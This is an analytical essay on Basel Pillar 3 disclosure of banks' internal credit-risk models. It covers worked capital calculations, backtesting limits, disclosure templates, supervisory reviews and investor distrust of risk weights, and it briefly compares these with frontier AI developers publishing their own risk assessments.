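# Basel Pillar 3 Disclosure as a Model for Publishing AI Risk Assessments

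## How publishing risk figures is supposed to discipline banks

Pillar 3 is the part of the Basel bank rules that requires banks to publish standard information on their risks and capital. The rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of supervisors and central bankers that the central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries set up in 1975. The Committee's standards bind banks only once national authorities write them into their own rules. Basel II, the second version of the standards, introduced Pillar 3 in 2004, and later revisions have kept it. The Financial Stability Board (2019) summarizes its aim as promoting market discipline by letting outsiders learn more of what a bank knows about its own risks and compare one bank with another.

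### Capital and risk-weighted assets

Banks lend mostly other people's money. A bank with 100 million in loans might fund them with 92 million of deposits and borrowing and 8 million from its shareholders. The 8 million is its capital, the part of its funding that nobody can demand back, so losses fall on it first. If borrowers fail to repay 5 million, the shareholders bear the whole loss, but if they fail to repay 9 million, the bank owes more than it owns.

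The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) distinguishes expected loss, the average that a bank can forecast for a year, from unexpected loss, the occasional peak far above that average. Banks cover expected losses through the interest they charge and the provisions they set aside, and they hold capital to absorb the peaks. A bank with less capital is more likely to fail, but the Committee acknowledges that banks have an incentive to hold as little as possible, because reducing capital frees resources for profitable investment.

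The Basel rules multiply each of a bank's exposures by a weight for its risk, so a loan to a struggling retailer counts for more than an equal loan to a rich government. The sum is the bank's risk-weighted assets (RWA). The capital ratio is the bank's capital divided by its RWA, with a basic minimum of 8%. The ratio therefore depends heavily on who sets the weights. Under the standardised approach, the regulator sets them. Since Basel II, a bank may instead use an internal model, its own method for estimating risk, if its supervisor approves. For loans, the Committee calls this the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach.

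Even then, the bank only supplies estimates, which the Committee's formula turns into a weight. The probability of default (PD) is the estimated chance that a borrower defaults within a year. Loss given default is the share of the exposure that the bank expects to lose if the borrower defaults, after selling the collateral and recovering what it can. Exposure at default is the amount outstanding when the borrower defaults. Every IRB bank estimates PDs, and banks on the advanced version also estimate the other two. The product of all three is the expected loss.

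### A loan of 100 million

Suppose a bank lends 100 million to a large company, with a maturity of 2.5 years and an LGD of 45%, and puts the PD at 1%. The expected loss is 450,000 a year. To get from there to capital, the formula estimates the loss in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse, and takes off the expected loss:

K = [LGD × N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD × LGD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

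K is the capital requirement as a share of the loan. N is the standard normal distribution function and G is its inverse. In the model behind the formula, a company defaults when the value of its assets drops below a threshold, G(PD). G(0.999) represents the state of the economy in a one-in-a-thousand year. R, the asset correlation, measures how closely the borrower's fortunes follow the economy; for large companies the Committee sets it between 12% and 24%, with higher values for safer borrowers. M is the maturity in years, and b, which depends on the PD, adjusts for the chance that a longer loan deteriorates before it falls due. RWA equal 12.5 × K × the exposure, where 12.5 is the reciprocal of 8%.

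Here is the calculation at a PD of 1%, and again at half that.

| | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.45 million | 0.225 million |
| Asset correlation (R) | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Default rate in the one-in-a-thousand year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that year beyond the expected loss | 5.86 million | 4.17 million |
| Multiplier for maturity | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Risk weight | 92.32% | 69.61% |
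| Risk-weighted assets | 92.32 million | 69.61 million |
| Capital at 8% | 7.39 million | 5.57 million |

The two risk weights match the Basel II table in the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019). Halving the PD cuts the capital requirement by a quarter rather than half, because the default rate in the bad year falls by only about 30% and the maturity multiplier rises. Capital is proportional to LGD, so if the bank also lowers its LGD from 45% to 40%, the requirement falls to 4.95 million, a third below the original requirement. Parts of the formula have changed since 2004, but the current chapter of the rules, the Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, still derives RWA from the same estimates.

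The borrower is the same company in both columns, and only the bank's estimate of its PD differs. A lower estimate lets the bank lend more with the same capital. Capital of 7.39 million supports 100 million of such loans at a PD of 1% and about 133 million at 0.5%. The bank could instead keep its lending unchanged and report a higher capital ratio. If it had 10 million of capital and only this 100 million loan, lowering the PD from 1% to 0.5% would raise its ratio from 10.8% to 14.4%, and anyone who judged the bank by that ratio would conclude that it had become safer.

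Optimism of this kind is hard to detect because banks can't observe a PD directly. They have to estimate it from defaults, which cluster in bad years. Under the formula's own assumptions, a large and varied book of loans with a true PD of 1% would show a default rate below 0.5% in about half of all years, because a few terrible years pull the average up. A bank that estimated the PD at 0.5% could cite a run of good years as confirmation, and might sincerely believe it. The Committee knew that estimates would contain errors, and gave this as one reason for setting the confidence level as high as 99.9%. But that margin applies equally to every bank, so it doesn't separate careful estimates from flattering ones. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, many investors suspected that plenty of banks' estimates were flattering.

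### Why there is a third pillar

Basel II has three parts. Pillar 1 sets the minimum capital requirement, including the formula above. Pillar 2 is supervisory review, in which the supervisor examines whether a bank's capital fits its overall risk and steps in if it does not. Pillar 3 is disclosure. *The New Basel Capital Accord* (2003), a consultation draft from the Basel Committee, describes the purpose of Pillar 3 as complementing the other two.

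Public scrutiny could add to supervision, even though supervisors already see confidential information about banks. In *Market discipline and financial stability*, a speech he gave as head of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Crockett (2001) conceded that supervisors have better access to information but saw no obvious advantage in their ability to process it. He thought markets were at their best when ranking one institution's risk against another's. Another concern was that large banks had become too complex for traditional supervisory tools.

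The case for disclosure became more pressing when banks began using internal models to calculate part of their own capital requirements. Lopez (2003), in *Disclosure as a Supervisory Tool*, explains that because the new rules relied more on banks' models, the proposed disclosures covered the models' main parameters, including probability of default (PD) and loss given default (LGD), along with a record of actual losses. The risk-weight formula is public, so a reader who has a bank's PD and LGD for a class of loans can roughly recompute the risk weight. The reader cannot recompute the PD and can only check it by comparing it with other banks' figures for similar borrowers or with the defaults that later occur.

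The Basel Committee's *Working Paper on Pillar 3* (2001) also proposed that a bank would lose permission to use the IRB approach if it failed to publish the required information on its rating system. The paper rejected a direct capital charge for missing disclosures and left other cases to national supervisors, who could use whatever powers they had, from private persuasion to fines.

### Monitoring and influence

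"Market discipline" can mean either monitoring or influence, a distinction Bliss and Flannery (2000) draw in *Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies*. Monitoring means that investors accurately understand changes in a firm's condition and promptly incorporate them into its share and bond prices. Influence means that a change in those prices leads managers to counteract a deterioration in the firm's condition. Evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for the other. The Basel Committee makes the same distinction in its presentation of Pillar 3.

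Bliss and Flannery found plenty of earlier evidence for monitoring but very little for influence, so they tested for influence in 107 US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) between 1986 and early 1998, a sample of 2,490 company-quarters. They checked whether moves in a company's share and bond prices preceded changes in what its managers did, using several measures of the price signal, many managerial actions and various time lags. They found only weak and mixed evidence, weakest for bondholders, and wrote that influence remained "more a matter of faith than of empirical evidence."

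Part of the trouble is that shareholders and bondholders want different things. Shareholders' gains are unlimited if a risk pays off, and they lose at most their stake if it doesn't. Bondholders get a fixed return at best, so they mainly want the bank to avoid default. In 35% of the company-quarters, share and bond returns moved in opposite directions, so a manager who wanted to follow the market would have had to choose between the two.

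The test detects only managers who change course after prices move. It would miss a bank that never takes a risk because its treasurer knows how bondholders would respond, so the result doesn't rule out discipline by anticipation. It does mean that a fall in share price after a bad disclosure is evidence only of monitoring, and that a claim of influence also needs evidence that the bank behaved differently.

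The same data also predate Pillar 3, so they don't show whether better information would have given investors the influence they lacked. But if investors were already judging banks' condition fairly well, a lack of information was probably not the main obstacle.

### The chain from a published figure to a change in conduct

Crockett listed four things that market discipline requires: enough information, the ability to process it correctly, the right incentives, and a mechanism for exercising the discipline. Applied to a published risk figure, and with Bliss and Flannery's influence as the end point, his list becomes a chain:

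- The bank publishes the figure.
- Outsiders can compare it with other banks' figures and understand what it means.
- Somebody with a stake in the bank's safety reads it.
- That reader's response costs the bank enough to change what it does.

If any of these fails, the figure changes nothing, however well the others hold.

Crockett argued that banks left to themselves publish too little, because whoever produces the information bears the cost while everyone benefits, and because managers are most reluctant to disclose when the news is bad. He cited Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998, whose trading partners had known little about its positions. Mandatory disclosure solves some of this but leaves banks a good deal of discretion. Lopez notes that a bank may withhold proprietary details if it describes the subject in general terms and explains the omission,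 and that the bank itself judges which items are material. BIS's *Pillar 3 framework* (2019), a summary of the revised rules, confirms that they do not require an outside audit, only the internal review that a bank applies to the management commentary in its financial reports.

Comparability is one of the five principles in that framework, and experience with value-at-risk, an older risk figure, shows why it needed stating. Value-at-risk is an estimate of the trading loss that a bank will exceed only with some small probability over a set period. Lopez reports a Federal Reserve case study in which banks' value-at-risk disclosures varied in detail and had no clear connection with their trading results in the turbulent third quarter of 1998. He also reports Philippe Jorion's finding that value-at-risk disclosures predicted the variability of banks' trading revenues reasonably well. Both findings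 may be right, since a figure can be informative on average and still fail in the quarter when people most need it.

Comparing banks' disclosures can't reveal an error they all share, even if they use the same template. Crockett argued that markets judge relative risk decently but judge the risk of the whole system badly. The usual indicators of risk are lowest near the peak of a boom, when hindsight shows the danger was greatest. An analyst can question why one bank assigns a PD of 0.5% to companies that its rivals put at 1%, but will see no discrepancy if every bank underestimates the risk and reports 0.5%.

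In *Enhancing financial stability*, a speech he gave as a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, Kohn warned that greater transparency is not enough by itself, because market participants have no reason to monitor a bank unless they know their own funds are at risk. Fully insured depositors have no such reason, and bondholders who expect a government rescue have little. Shareholders do have money at risk, but they may well approve of an optimistic probability of default, because it lets the bank earn the same profit on less capital. The natural reader of a risk disclosure is therefore a creditor who would lose money if the bank failed and doesn't expect a rescue.

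The loan gives a rough idea of how much more that creditor would have to charge. The lower PD saved the bank 1.82 million of capital. If shareholders expect a return eight percentage points above what the bank pays on its debt, that saving is worth about 145,000 a year. If all the lenders behind the remaining 94 million of funding recognised that the estimate was optimistic, an extra 0.15 of a percentage point in interest would wipe out the gain. If only 20 million came from creditors who were exposed and paying attention, they would have to charge about 0.7 of a point more. The fewer such creditors there are, the more each must charge, and a mild rise in bond yields after a disclosure could still leave the bank much better off keeping the optimistic estimate.

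The timing of market pressure matters as well as its size. Crockett doubted that funding costs rise early enough to stop risks from building up. Refusing to lend is more effective, but lenders tend to do it late and all at once, and the extreme case is a bank run. Bliss and Flannery's example of creditors who certainly influenced a company is Penn Central, a railway whose short-term lenders forced it into bankruptcy by refusing to renew their loans. Pillar 3's designers hoped instead for steady pressure in ordinary times, and Bliss and Flannery found little of that.

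Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are in a similar position to banks. They judge for themselves how likely their models are to contribute to severe harm, and they publish some of that judgement in the system cards that accompany new models and, in Anthropic's case, in periodic Risk Reports. They too can gain financially from a reassuring answer, which can allow an earlier release or fewer costly safeguards. But they have no common formula for getting from evidence to conclusion, as Basel has for getting from a PD to a risk weight, so an outsider who has the inputs still cannot recompute the result. It is also much less clear who would put pressure on developers as worried creditors do on banks.

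## What banks must publish about their models

When Basel II introduced Pillar 3 in 2004, it let banks decide how to present most of the required information. *Pillar 3 disclosures* (Calver and Owladi, 2017), a Bank of England article, identifies the lack of templates as the main problem, because it made banks hard to compare and made it easier for a bank to obscure its position. The credit risk disclosures, for example, consisted of five tables in a flexible format. A bank had to split its modelled loans across enough probability-of-default grades to separate good risks from bad, but it chose the grades itself, and they didn't have to match other banks' grades.

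### How the templates came about

Calver and Owladi describe two ways in which opaque banks made the financial crisis worse. Before the crisis, investors lent to risky banks on much the same terms as to sound ones. Once it began, they couldn't tell which banks were in danger, so funding costs rose even for the healthier ones. Pillar 3 can't be blamed for all of this, because the UK, for one, did not fully implement Basel II until 2008, after the crisis had begun. But the Basel Committee concluded that its disclosure rules had failed to reveal banks' material risks, and it revised them repeatedly over the next decade.

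The 2009 revision dealt mainly with securitisations, which are bonds backed by pools of loans, and with resecuritisations, which repackage those bonds. Banks had lost heavily on both, and outsiders often had little idea how much of either a bank held.

In 2012 the Financial Stability Board set up the Enhanced Disclosure Task Force, with members from banks, asset managers, auditors and rating agencies. The task force found banks' reports disjointed and often vague or legalistic, and made 32 recommendations. Banks then graded their own progress. When the task force's User Group checked those grades in 2015, it found that banks had implemented less than they claimed, particularly on credit risk.

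The Committee's 2015 revision took away much of the banks' discretion over format by introducing standard templates, some fixed and some flexible. *Pillar 3* (2022), an explainer from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, says investors had complained that Pillar 3 information was hard to find and lacked clear definitions. According to BIS, the standard sets every row and column of a fixed template. In a flexible template, the bank may choose the layout but must give comparable information in similar detail. The revised standard had ten templates and five tables for credit risk, which the major UK banks first used in their reports for the end of 2016.

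Two further revisions followed. In 2017 the Committee combined its disclosure requirements into one standard and added a dashboard of key ratios so that readers could see a bank's position at a glance. It also required the largest banks to disclose the debt that would absorb losses if they failed. This addressed Kohn's earlier concern that creditors who expect a rescue have little reason to read about a bank's risks.

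The 2018 revision responded to doubts about banks' models. A bank can fill in every template correctly and still report figures from a model that understates risk, so the Committee required banks to publish their modelled risk-weighted assets next to the figure that the standardised approach would give.

Calver and Owladi found that the Pillar 3 reports of the six largest UK banks and building societies grew steadily longer between 2008 and 2016, despite common templates. The reports also differed widely in length, which suggested that banks were still presenting the information in different ways.

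### Reading a model from outside

Template CR6 is probably the most revealing in the Basel Committee's chapter on credit risk disclosure. In it, a bank sorts its modelled loans of each type into fixed bands by probability of default. For each band, it reports the amount outstanding, the number of borrowers, the averages for probability of default, loss given default and maturity, and the resulting risk-weighted assets.

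With these figures, an outsider can put the averages into the risk-weight formula and compare the result with the bank's RWA. The match will only be approximate, because capital rises less than proportionally with PD. For example, if half the money in the 0.75% to 2.5% PD band is at each end, with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years, the true average risk weight is about 102%. The formula applied to the average PD gives about 108%. An error of 6% is small enough for the check to catch a serious arithmetic mistake.

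An outsider can also see that one bank assigns most of its corporate lending a probability of default below 0.5%, while a rival assigns most of its lending a higher one. CR6 doesn't show whether the first bank has safer customers or a model that gives lower estimates for the same borrowers. Comparing how both banks rate the same borrower would help settle this, but the template doesn't identify borrowers. The banks also don't publish their loan-level data, the default histories of individual borrowers or the code of their models.

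Banks have to describe their methods in words. The Bank of England's *Annex XXII credit risk IRB disclosure instructions*, for instance, require a bank to explain how it estimates loss given default (LGD) for loans that rarely default, and how long it typically takes to close a defaulted exposure. Readers may learn from these descriptions that a method is crude, but they can't rerun the method from them.

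Calver and Owladi compared the private returns that banks send to supervisors with what banks published, and found that the returns contained a far wider range of figures on modelled credit risk. They thought banks could publish more of this information, but not all of it. Publishing details of large exposures could damage a bank commercially, and early news that a bank was borrowing from the central bank in an emergency could set off a run.

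Template CR8 is a quarterly statement of why modelled credit RWA changed. The bank starts from the previous quarter's figure and attributes the change to causes such as growth in lending, borrower quality, model updates, changes in regulation and exchange rates. For the 100 million loan from the previous section, cutting the PD from 1% to 0.5% lowers RWA by 22.7 million. That fall belongs under asset quality if the bank moved the borrower to a better grade because its finances improved, but under model updates if the bank changed the model and the borrower is no different.

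A large negative figure for model updates is therefore a good reason to question a bank. But the bank doesn't have to break the figure down by model, and an increase from one model can cancel a decrease from another. The bank also decides which cause each change is attributed to.

Templates CMS1 and CMS2 date from the 2018 revision. For each type of risk, CMS1 compares a bank's actual RWA with the RWA it would have if it used the standardised approach throughout. CMS2 makes the same comparison for each class of credit exposure. Both templates accompany the output floor, which limits how far modelled RWA can fall below the standardised figure.

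The standardised weight for an unrated company is typically 100%, so the 100 million loan would appear as 92.32 million of modelled RWA against 100 million standardised. After the cut in the PD, the modelled figure would be 69.61 million, and the gap would have grown from about 8 million to 30 million even though the borrower hadn't changed. The comparison gives outsiders a benchmark that doesn't depend on the bank's model. But the benchmark is crude. It gives much the same weight to an excellent unrated company and a mediocre one, so a bank that lends only to excellent companies should show a large gap. Readers can use the template to find the portfolios where the model matters most, but not to establish that the model is wrong.

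### Sixteen defaults where the model implied ten

Backtesting, which compares a model's predictions with what happened, is a more direct test. It works best for trading models, because they make a new prediction every day. Under the 2015 standard, a bank with an approved trading model published its daily value-at-risk estimates alongside its actual gains and losses, and commented on the outliers.

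If a model puts the chance of a loss larger than its estimate at 1% a day, a year of 250 trading days should contain two or three such losses. Supervisors start to raise the capital requirement at five. A correct model would produce five or more in about 11% of years, assuming days are independent. If the true rate were 3% a day, this would happen in about 87% of years, so a year of results will probably reveal a bank that badly understates its trading risk. But large losses tend to cluster in turbulent weeks, and a calm year tests the model very little. Readers also can't see the bank's positions, so they can't judge how well the model would perform in a shock that hasn't happened yet.

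Banks have far less data for testing credit models, because each loan produces only one result a year and that result is nearly always "no default". In template CR9, a bank reports the probabilities of default it estimated and the defaults that followed, for each risk band.

Suppose a bank estimates a PD of 0.5% for a band of 2,000 borrowers, which implies 10 defaults, and 16 occur. If defaults were independent, a correct PD would lead to 16 or more just under 5% of the time, and many readers would take that as a sign that the bank had been optimistic.

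But defaults aren't independent, because a recession hurts most borrowers at once. The risk-weight formula assumes an asset correlation of 21.3% for large companies at this PD. With that correlation, a bank whose estimate was correct would still see 16 or more defaults in about 18% of years, so it could reasonably attribute them to a bad year rather than a wrong estimate.

The table repeats the calculation with a correlation of 5%, because regulators set the value in the formula and the true correlation may be lower. The last row gives the chance of catching a bank whose borrowers have a true PD of 1%, twice what it reported.

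| | Independent defaults | Correlation of 5% | Correlation set by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of 16 or more defaults if the PD of 0.5% is correct | 4.8% | 18% | 18% |
| Defaults needed to bring that chance down to about 5% | 16 | 25 | 42 |
| Chance of reaching that number if the true PD is 1% | 84% | 28% | 13% |

Under the formula's assumptions, a bank that halved its probabilities of default would pass a one-year test about seven times in eight. A reader who didn't know the correlation wouldn't know whether to start worrying at 16 defaults or at 42.

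Data from more years makes it easier to tell whether a bank's probability of default (PD) estimates were too low or it just had a poor year, and CR9 includes an average default rate over at least five years. But five years can easily pass without a recession. Comparison with other banks may be more useful, because banks that lend to similar borrowers in the same country go through the same economy. If most of them had fewer defaults than their PDs implied and one had 60% more, a poor year would be unlikely to explain the difference. Standard templates make this comparison easier.

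Even this is of little use for the safest borrowers. A band of 600 borrowers with a PD of 0.05% has an expected 0.3 defaults a year. It will have no defaults in 74% of years if the PD is correct, in 55% if the true PD is twice as high, and in 22% if it is five times as high. A single default doesn't show that the PD is wrong, since a correct model would produce at least one about every fourth year. The band would need 33 years to reach 10 expected defaults, and the bank would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

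These bands matter for capital because they hold many of the loans to governments, other banks and the largest companies. In the Basel Committee's illustrative table, a loan to a company with an LGD of 45% has a risk weight of 29.65% at a PD of 0.1% and 19.65% at 0.05%. Halving the PD therefore cuts the required capital by a third, compared with a quarter for the riskier borrower in the previous section. Outsiders have almost no chance of detecting such an understatement from defaults.

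CR9 also covers only the PD. For LGD, it gives outsiders no comparable record of predicted and actual losses.

### Blank templates and mismatched figures

Banks have not always filled in the templates properly. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts the detailed disclosure rules, examined the end-2018 reports of 12 systemically important banks. The EBA (2020) found that common formats had made reports more consistent, but that banks had omitted information without explanation, made reports hard to find and included too little in their interim reports. Banks also calculated changes between periods in different ways, which would undermine a template like CR8.

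Risk.net, a trade publication that has drawn on Pillar 3 reports for hundreds of articles, responded to the EBA's assessment with a blunter opinion piece, *The open data revolution in banking falls short*. It complained that some mandatory templates were partly or wholly empty and that labels were inconsistent. Of the large US banks, only JP Morgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo published detailed RWA for counterparty credit risk, the risk that the other side of a derivative or similar trade defaults. The reports do have readers despite these faults. Risk.net said that analysts on earnings calls commonly ask why RWA have moved, and that executives often answer by pointing to their disclosures.

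More recent evidence comes from supervisors who compared banks' public figures with the returns banks file privately with them. The EBA's *Peer Review on Pillar 3 Disclosures* (2026) covers the work of six supervisors between June 2023 and June 2025. In its 2024 assessment, Portugal's central bank asked 22 of the 23 smaller banks it supervises to republish information. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, also found mismatches, and 36 banks, about a third of those it assessed, republished their reports for the end of 2024.

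According to an ECB note (2025), all 36 corrected the key metrics template, the dashboard that the Committee had added to give readers a quick overview. In another 12 resubmissions of key metrics, banks instead corrected the data they had given their supervisor. Eighteen banks were to correct their key metrics in a future report.

The ECB's threshold for a material mismatch was 100 million euros or a relative difference of 20%, so some of these errors may have been large. But they look more careless than deliberate. The EBA notes that many of the problems had technical or procedural causes, and a bank trying to mislead investors would be unlikely to misstate a figure that supervisors could check against their own files.

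A more important limitation of the checks is that reconciling the two sets of figures confirms only that the bank gave the same number to both audiences. An optimistic PD will pass if the bank used it in both places. The ECB also stopped requiring line-by-line reviews in 2022 because they took too many resources for the risk involved. Its yearly exercise now covers the main regulatory ratios and one chosen topic, which was climate risk from 2023 to 2025. Supervisory teams could still review other templates when needed, but the ECB did not routinely check the ones that disclose information about credit models.

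Sweden's supervisor does not regularly check Pillar 3 reports, because it doesn't regard non-compliance as a significant risk to financial stability. The EBA rated it "not applied" on three of four benchmarks. It gave Italy and Portugal the top rating on all four, and France on three. French supervisors reported no serious findings in three years, which is hard to reconcile with the Portuguese result. French banks may be more careful, or Portuguese supervisors may look harder, but the review includes no common test to show which.

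Penalties seem mild. French supervisors usually settle problems by email rather than with formal notices or fines. The ECB can refer severe cases to its enforcement division, and Polish law allows fines and the suspension of board members. None of the responses the EBA describes is as drastic as the loss of IRB permission that the Basel Committee proposed in 2001.

### Who vouches for the figures

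The rules do not require an outside audit, so the reliability of a bank's report depends largely on the bank's own controls. The 2015 standard requires the board to approve a disclosure policy. A senior officer, ideally a board member, must also attest in writing that the bank prepared the report under the controls the board agreed, but does not have to attest separately that the figures are right.

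Portugal asks for more than this. Its central bank reviews statements from each bank's compliance function, management body and supervisory body on whether the disclosure process is adequate, along with periodic assessments by an external firm. It still had to ask nearly every smaller bank to republish. The statements may have improved the disclosures, but they didn't remove the need for someone to check the numbers.

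Sweden instead relies on auditors, who examine the detailed capital information that banks must by law include in their financial statements. Calver and Owladi describe a similar arrangement for insurers in the UK, where the regulator requires an external audit of parts of their solvency reports. An audit should be good at catching a wrong total or a figure copied from the wrong column. It is less clear that an audit would help check a 0.5% probability of default for a borrower that never defaults, because the auditor has as little evidence as everyone else.

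### The European data hub

Until recently, anyone comparing European banks had to collect reports from each bank's website, usually as PDFs. In January 2026 the EBA opened a central database, the Pillar 3 data hub, for large and medium-sized banks across the European Economic Area. The EBA (2026) announced tools for comparing figures across banks and dates, and bulk downloads for researchers. It expected to have complete figures for June, September and December 2025 by June 2026. For dates from March 2026 onwards, banks must submit their disclosures to the hub before publishing them elsewhere, according to *The Pillar 3 Data Hub* by the consultancy Forvis Mazars.

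The hub should make it much easier to compare PDs and default rates. An analyst who once copied CR6 and CR9 out of dozens of documents can now download them as data and look for a bank whose defaults ran above its estimates while its peers' defaults fell below theirs. Banks still explain their methods in PDF reports.

The figures in the EBA's *Pillar 3 data hub* are no more reliable than the ones banks submit. The EBA says on its page about the hub that it neither rounds nor recalculates what it receives, although it does convert other currencies into euros. An error in that conversion affected some amounts until February 2026, and in March the EBA temporarily could not display nine templates, though users could still download the data. The figures also arrive late. The EBA expects quarterly reports within four months and year-end reports by the end of June, but these are not deadlines.

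The EBA plans to prepare small and non-complex banks' disclosures itself, using the data they already send to supervisors. It published a discussion paper on how to do so in June 2026, as Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA discussion paper on Pillar 3 Data Hub process to SNCIs* (2026) reports. This should end mismatches of the Portuguese kind, because the public and private figures will come from the same source. But under EU law a bank generally counts as small and non-complex only if it doesn't use internal models for its capital requirements, so the change will do little for the templates that matter most here. The ECB has recommended extending the method to all banks, but the PDs would still be the banks' own estimates.

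## Risk weights that investors could not explain

Many of banks' current credit templates go back to a dispute that began around 2011, when analysts started saying openly that they no longer believed banks' risk weights. Some European banks were reporting lower risk-weighted assets and attributing the fall to model changes and "data cleansing". Simon Samuels, Barclays' head of research on European bank shares, told Euromoney that these explanations made him uneasy. They raised the suspicion that banks were putting lower probabilities of default into their models to cut their capital requirements. Many banks had also reported falling risk-weighted assets during the recession of 2007–09, when one would expect borrowers to have become riskier.

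In 2012 Barclays surveyed 130 institutional investors who managed about $6 trillion in shares. Of these, 63% had less faith in banks' models than a year earlier, and 83% wanted regulators to remove banks' discretion over models altogether. Shareholders can profit from an optimistic PD, but those who can't tell which banks are optimistic have to doubt all of them, including the careful ones. The survey recorded opinions rather than trades, so it doesn't show that anyone sold shares as a result.

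### What the investors could see

An investor in 2012 could easily work out a bank's average risk weight by dividing its RWA by its total assets. *Why Markets Do Not Trust Basel II Internal Ratings-Based Approach* (Butt, 2013), a digest of Samuels's article for the CFA Institute, reports that Samuels did this from the 2011 annual reports of European banks and got figures from just over 30% to more than 70%. Many investors took a low average as a sign of cheating.

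The average risk weight can't support that conclusion, because a bank that mostly lends against houses should have a lower one than a bank that lends to small companies. Samuels (2013), in *Why markets do not trust Basel II Internal Ratings-Based Approach*, compared similar loans instead. He found that even two books of AAA loans could have quite different weights, because one had better collateral or the loans were at different ends of the grade. Investors could see the difference in the weights but not the reason for it, and Samuels wrote that they became less confident the more they investigated. This is awkward for the theory behind Pillar 3, which assumes that careful readers end up better informed.

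Haldane, then head of financial stability at the Bank of England, was also suspicious. In *Constraining discretion in bank regulation* (Haldane, 2013), he compared the use of internal models to marking your own exams. The average risk weight at 17 major international banks had fallen from over 70% in 1993 to below 40% at the end of 2011. Banks' leverage rose over much of the same period, and the financial crisis then revealed huge risks on their balance sheets. Haldane therefore doubted that banks' assets had become half as risky, or that banks had become twice as good at managing them. He thought it more likely that banks had gamed the system.

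That may be right, but the fall in average risk weights is weak evidence about banks' models. Banks couldn't use their own estimates of the probability of default to set capital requirements until Basel II took effect in 2007–08, and Euromoney's *Might banks cook their risk books in the heat of the moment?* put the average risk weight at 45% as early as 2005. If the two series are roughly comparable, most of the fall happened while regulators still set the weights on loans. In those years banks could lower their average by moving into assets with low weights, which Haldane also counts as gaming, but not by understating the probability of default.

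Haldane also cited a 2012 McKinsey survey in which 65% of firms said they were engaged in some form of "RWA optimisation". The term covers many practices, including unobjectionable ones such as lowering RWA by recording collateral the bank already holds.

### The task force's answer

In *Enhancing the Risk Disclosures of Banks* (2012), which contains its 32 recommendations, the Enhanced Disclosure Task Force accepted most of the investors' complaint. Banks disclosed very little about their models, so readers couldn't tell whether two banks' RWA differed because of their businesses or their models.

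The report lists what readers would need to know about a model, including its data, its assumptions, any manual overrides, and whether the PD describes current conditions or an average over good and bad years. Two banks can honestly assign the same borrower different PDs if one uses current conditions and the other an average, and the gap will widen and narrow with the economy. A reader who doesn't know this may mistake a difference in method for optimism.

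Five of the 32 recommendations deal with RWA. Banks should relate RWA to their business activities, show the capital requirement under each calculation method, and explain how their models have performed against actual defaults and losses. They should also publish a statement of why RWA changed during the period, and average PDs, LGDs and RWA for each internal grade, with the grades for companies, banks and governments mapped to credit rating agencies' scales.

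The mapping was probably the most useful idea for an investor trying to spot optimistic risk estimates. If one bank's PD for borrowers it considers equivalent to BBB is 0.1% and another's is 0.3%, the investor can suspect that the first bank may be optimistic without knowing who the borrowers are. But each bank does its own mapping, and many companies have no outside rating to check it against. Even among the large companies that the Basel Committee chose for the exercise described below, only a little over half had one.

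The recommendations were voluntary. UNSW's *Enhanced Disclosure Task Force publishes progress report* records that the banks, by their own count, followed 34% of them in their 2011 disclosures and 50% in 2012, and expected to reach 72% in 2013. According to Calver and Owladi, the Basel Committee drew on the recommendations when it revised Pillar 3, so parts of them eventually became compulsory.

### Thirty-two banks rate the same borrowers

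Supervisors, unlike investors, could ask several banks about the same borrower. Britain's Financial Services Authority had given 13 European banks an identical hypothetical loan book and asked for PDs, and Butt reports extreme variation in the answers. Haldane describes three such exercises with UK banks, in 2007, 2009 and 2011. PDs for the same assets differed between banks by a factor of five to ten, and risk weights by a factor of three to five, and the ranges showed no sign of shrinking. So regulators in London had evidence of the problem several years before investors began to complain about it.

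The largest exercise of this kind is in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013). It covered 32 large international banks from 13 jurisdictions: 17 from Europe, eight from Asia and Australia, and seven from North America. The Committee sent them a list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 large companies, and asked for each borrower's probability of default (PD). Banks on the advanced approach also had to give the loss given default (LGD).

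The borrowers were real. The portfolio was hypothetical only in that the Committee left out the size of the loans and usually told banks to assume ordinary unsecured debt. Banks were supposed to assess only borrowers to which they had actual exposure, so their answers were more likely to be the estimates they used for their own capital, and not ones made up for the exercise. For more than a third of the companies, at least ten banks gave a probability of default (PD).

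The banks mostly agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk but disagreed on how risky those borrowers were. Some also assigned lower probabilities of default to borrowers from their own region. That might be bias, or the banks might know local borrowers better.

The banks disagreed more about LGD. For many governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. A bank that assumes 45% holds three times as much capital as one that assumes 15%, for the same bond and the same PD. Many banks had applied one LGD to nearly all borrowers of a type, presumably because governments and large banks default so rarely that they had little data to estimate from.

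The Committee then calculated how much the banks' risk weights would still differ if the banks agreed on one of the two inputs. The figures below are the standard deviations of banks' risk weights, measured relative to the median bank's weight for the same borrower.

| | Governments | Banks | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' own PDs and LGDs | 110% | 43% | 22% |
| Same PD for every bank | 57% | 31% | 16% |
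| Same LGD for every bank | 31% | 24% | 14% |

If banks had agreed on loss given default (LGD), the spread would have shrunk more than if they had agreed on probability of default (PD), in all three groups. This matters for disclosure because backtesting under Pillar 3 has concentrated on PDs. The result may not hold for riskier borrowers, because the companies in the exercise were mostly large and fairly safe, which left less room for PDs to differ. When the Committee looked at banks' whole corporate portfolios, PD was the more important input.

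### From risk weights to capital ratios

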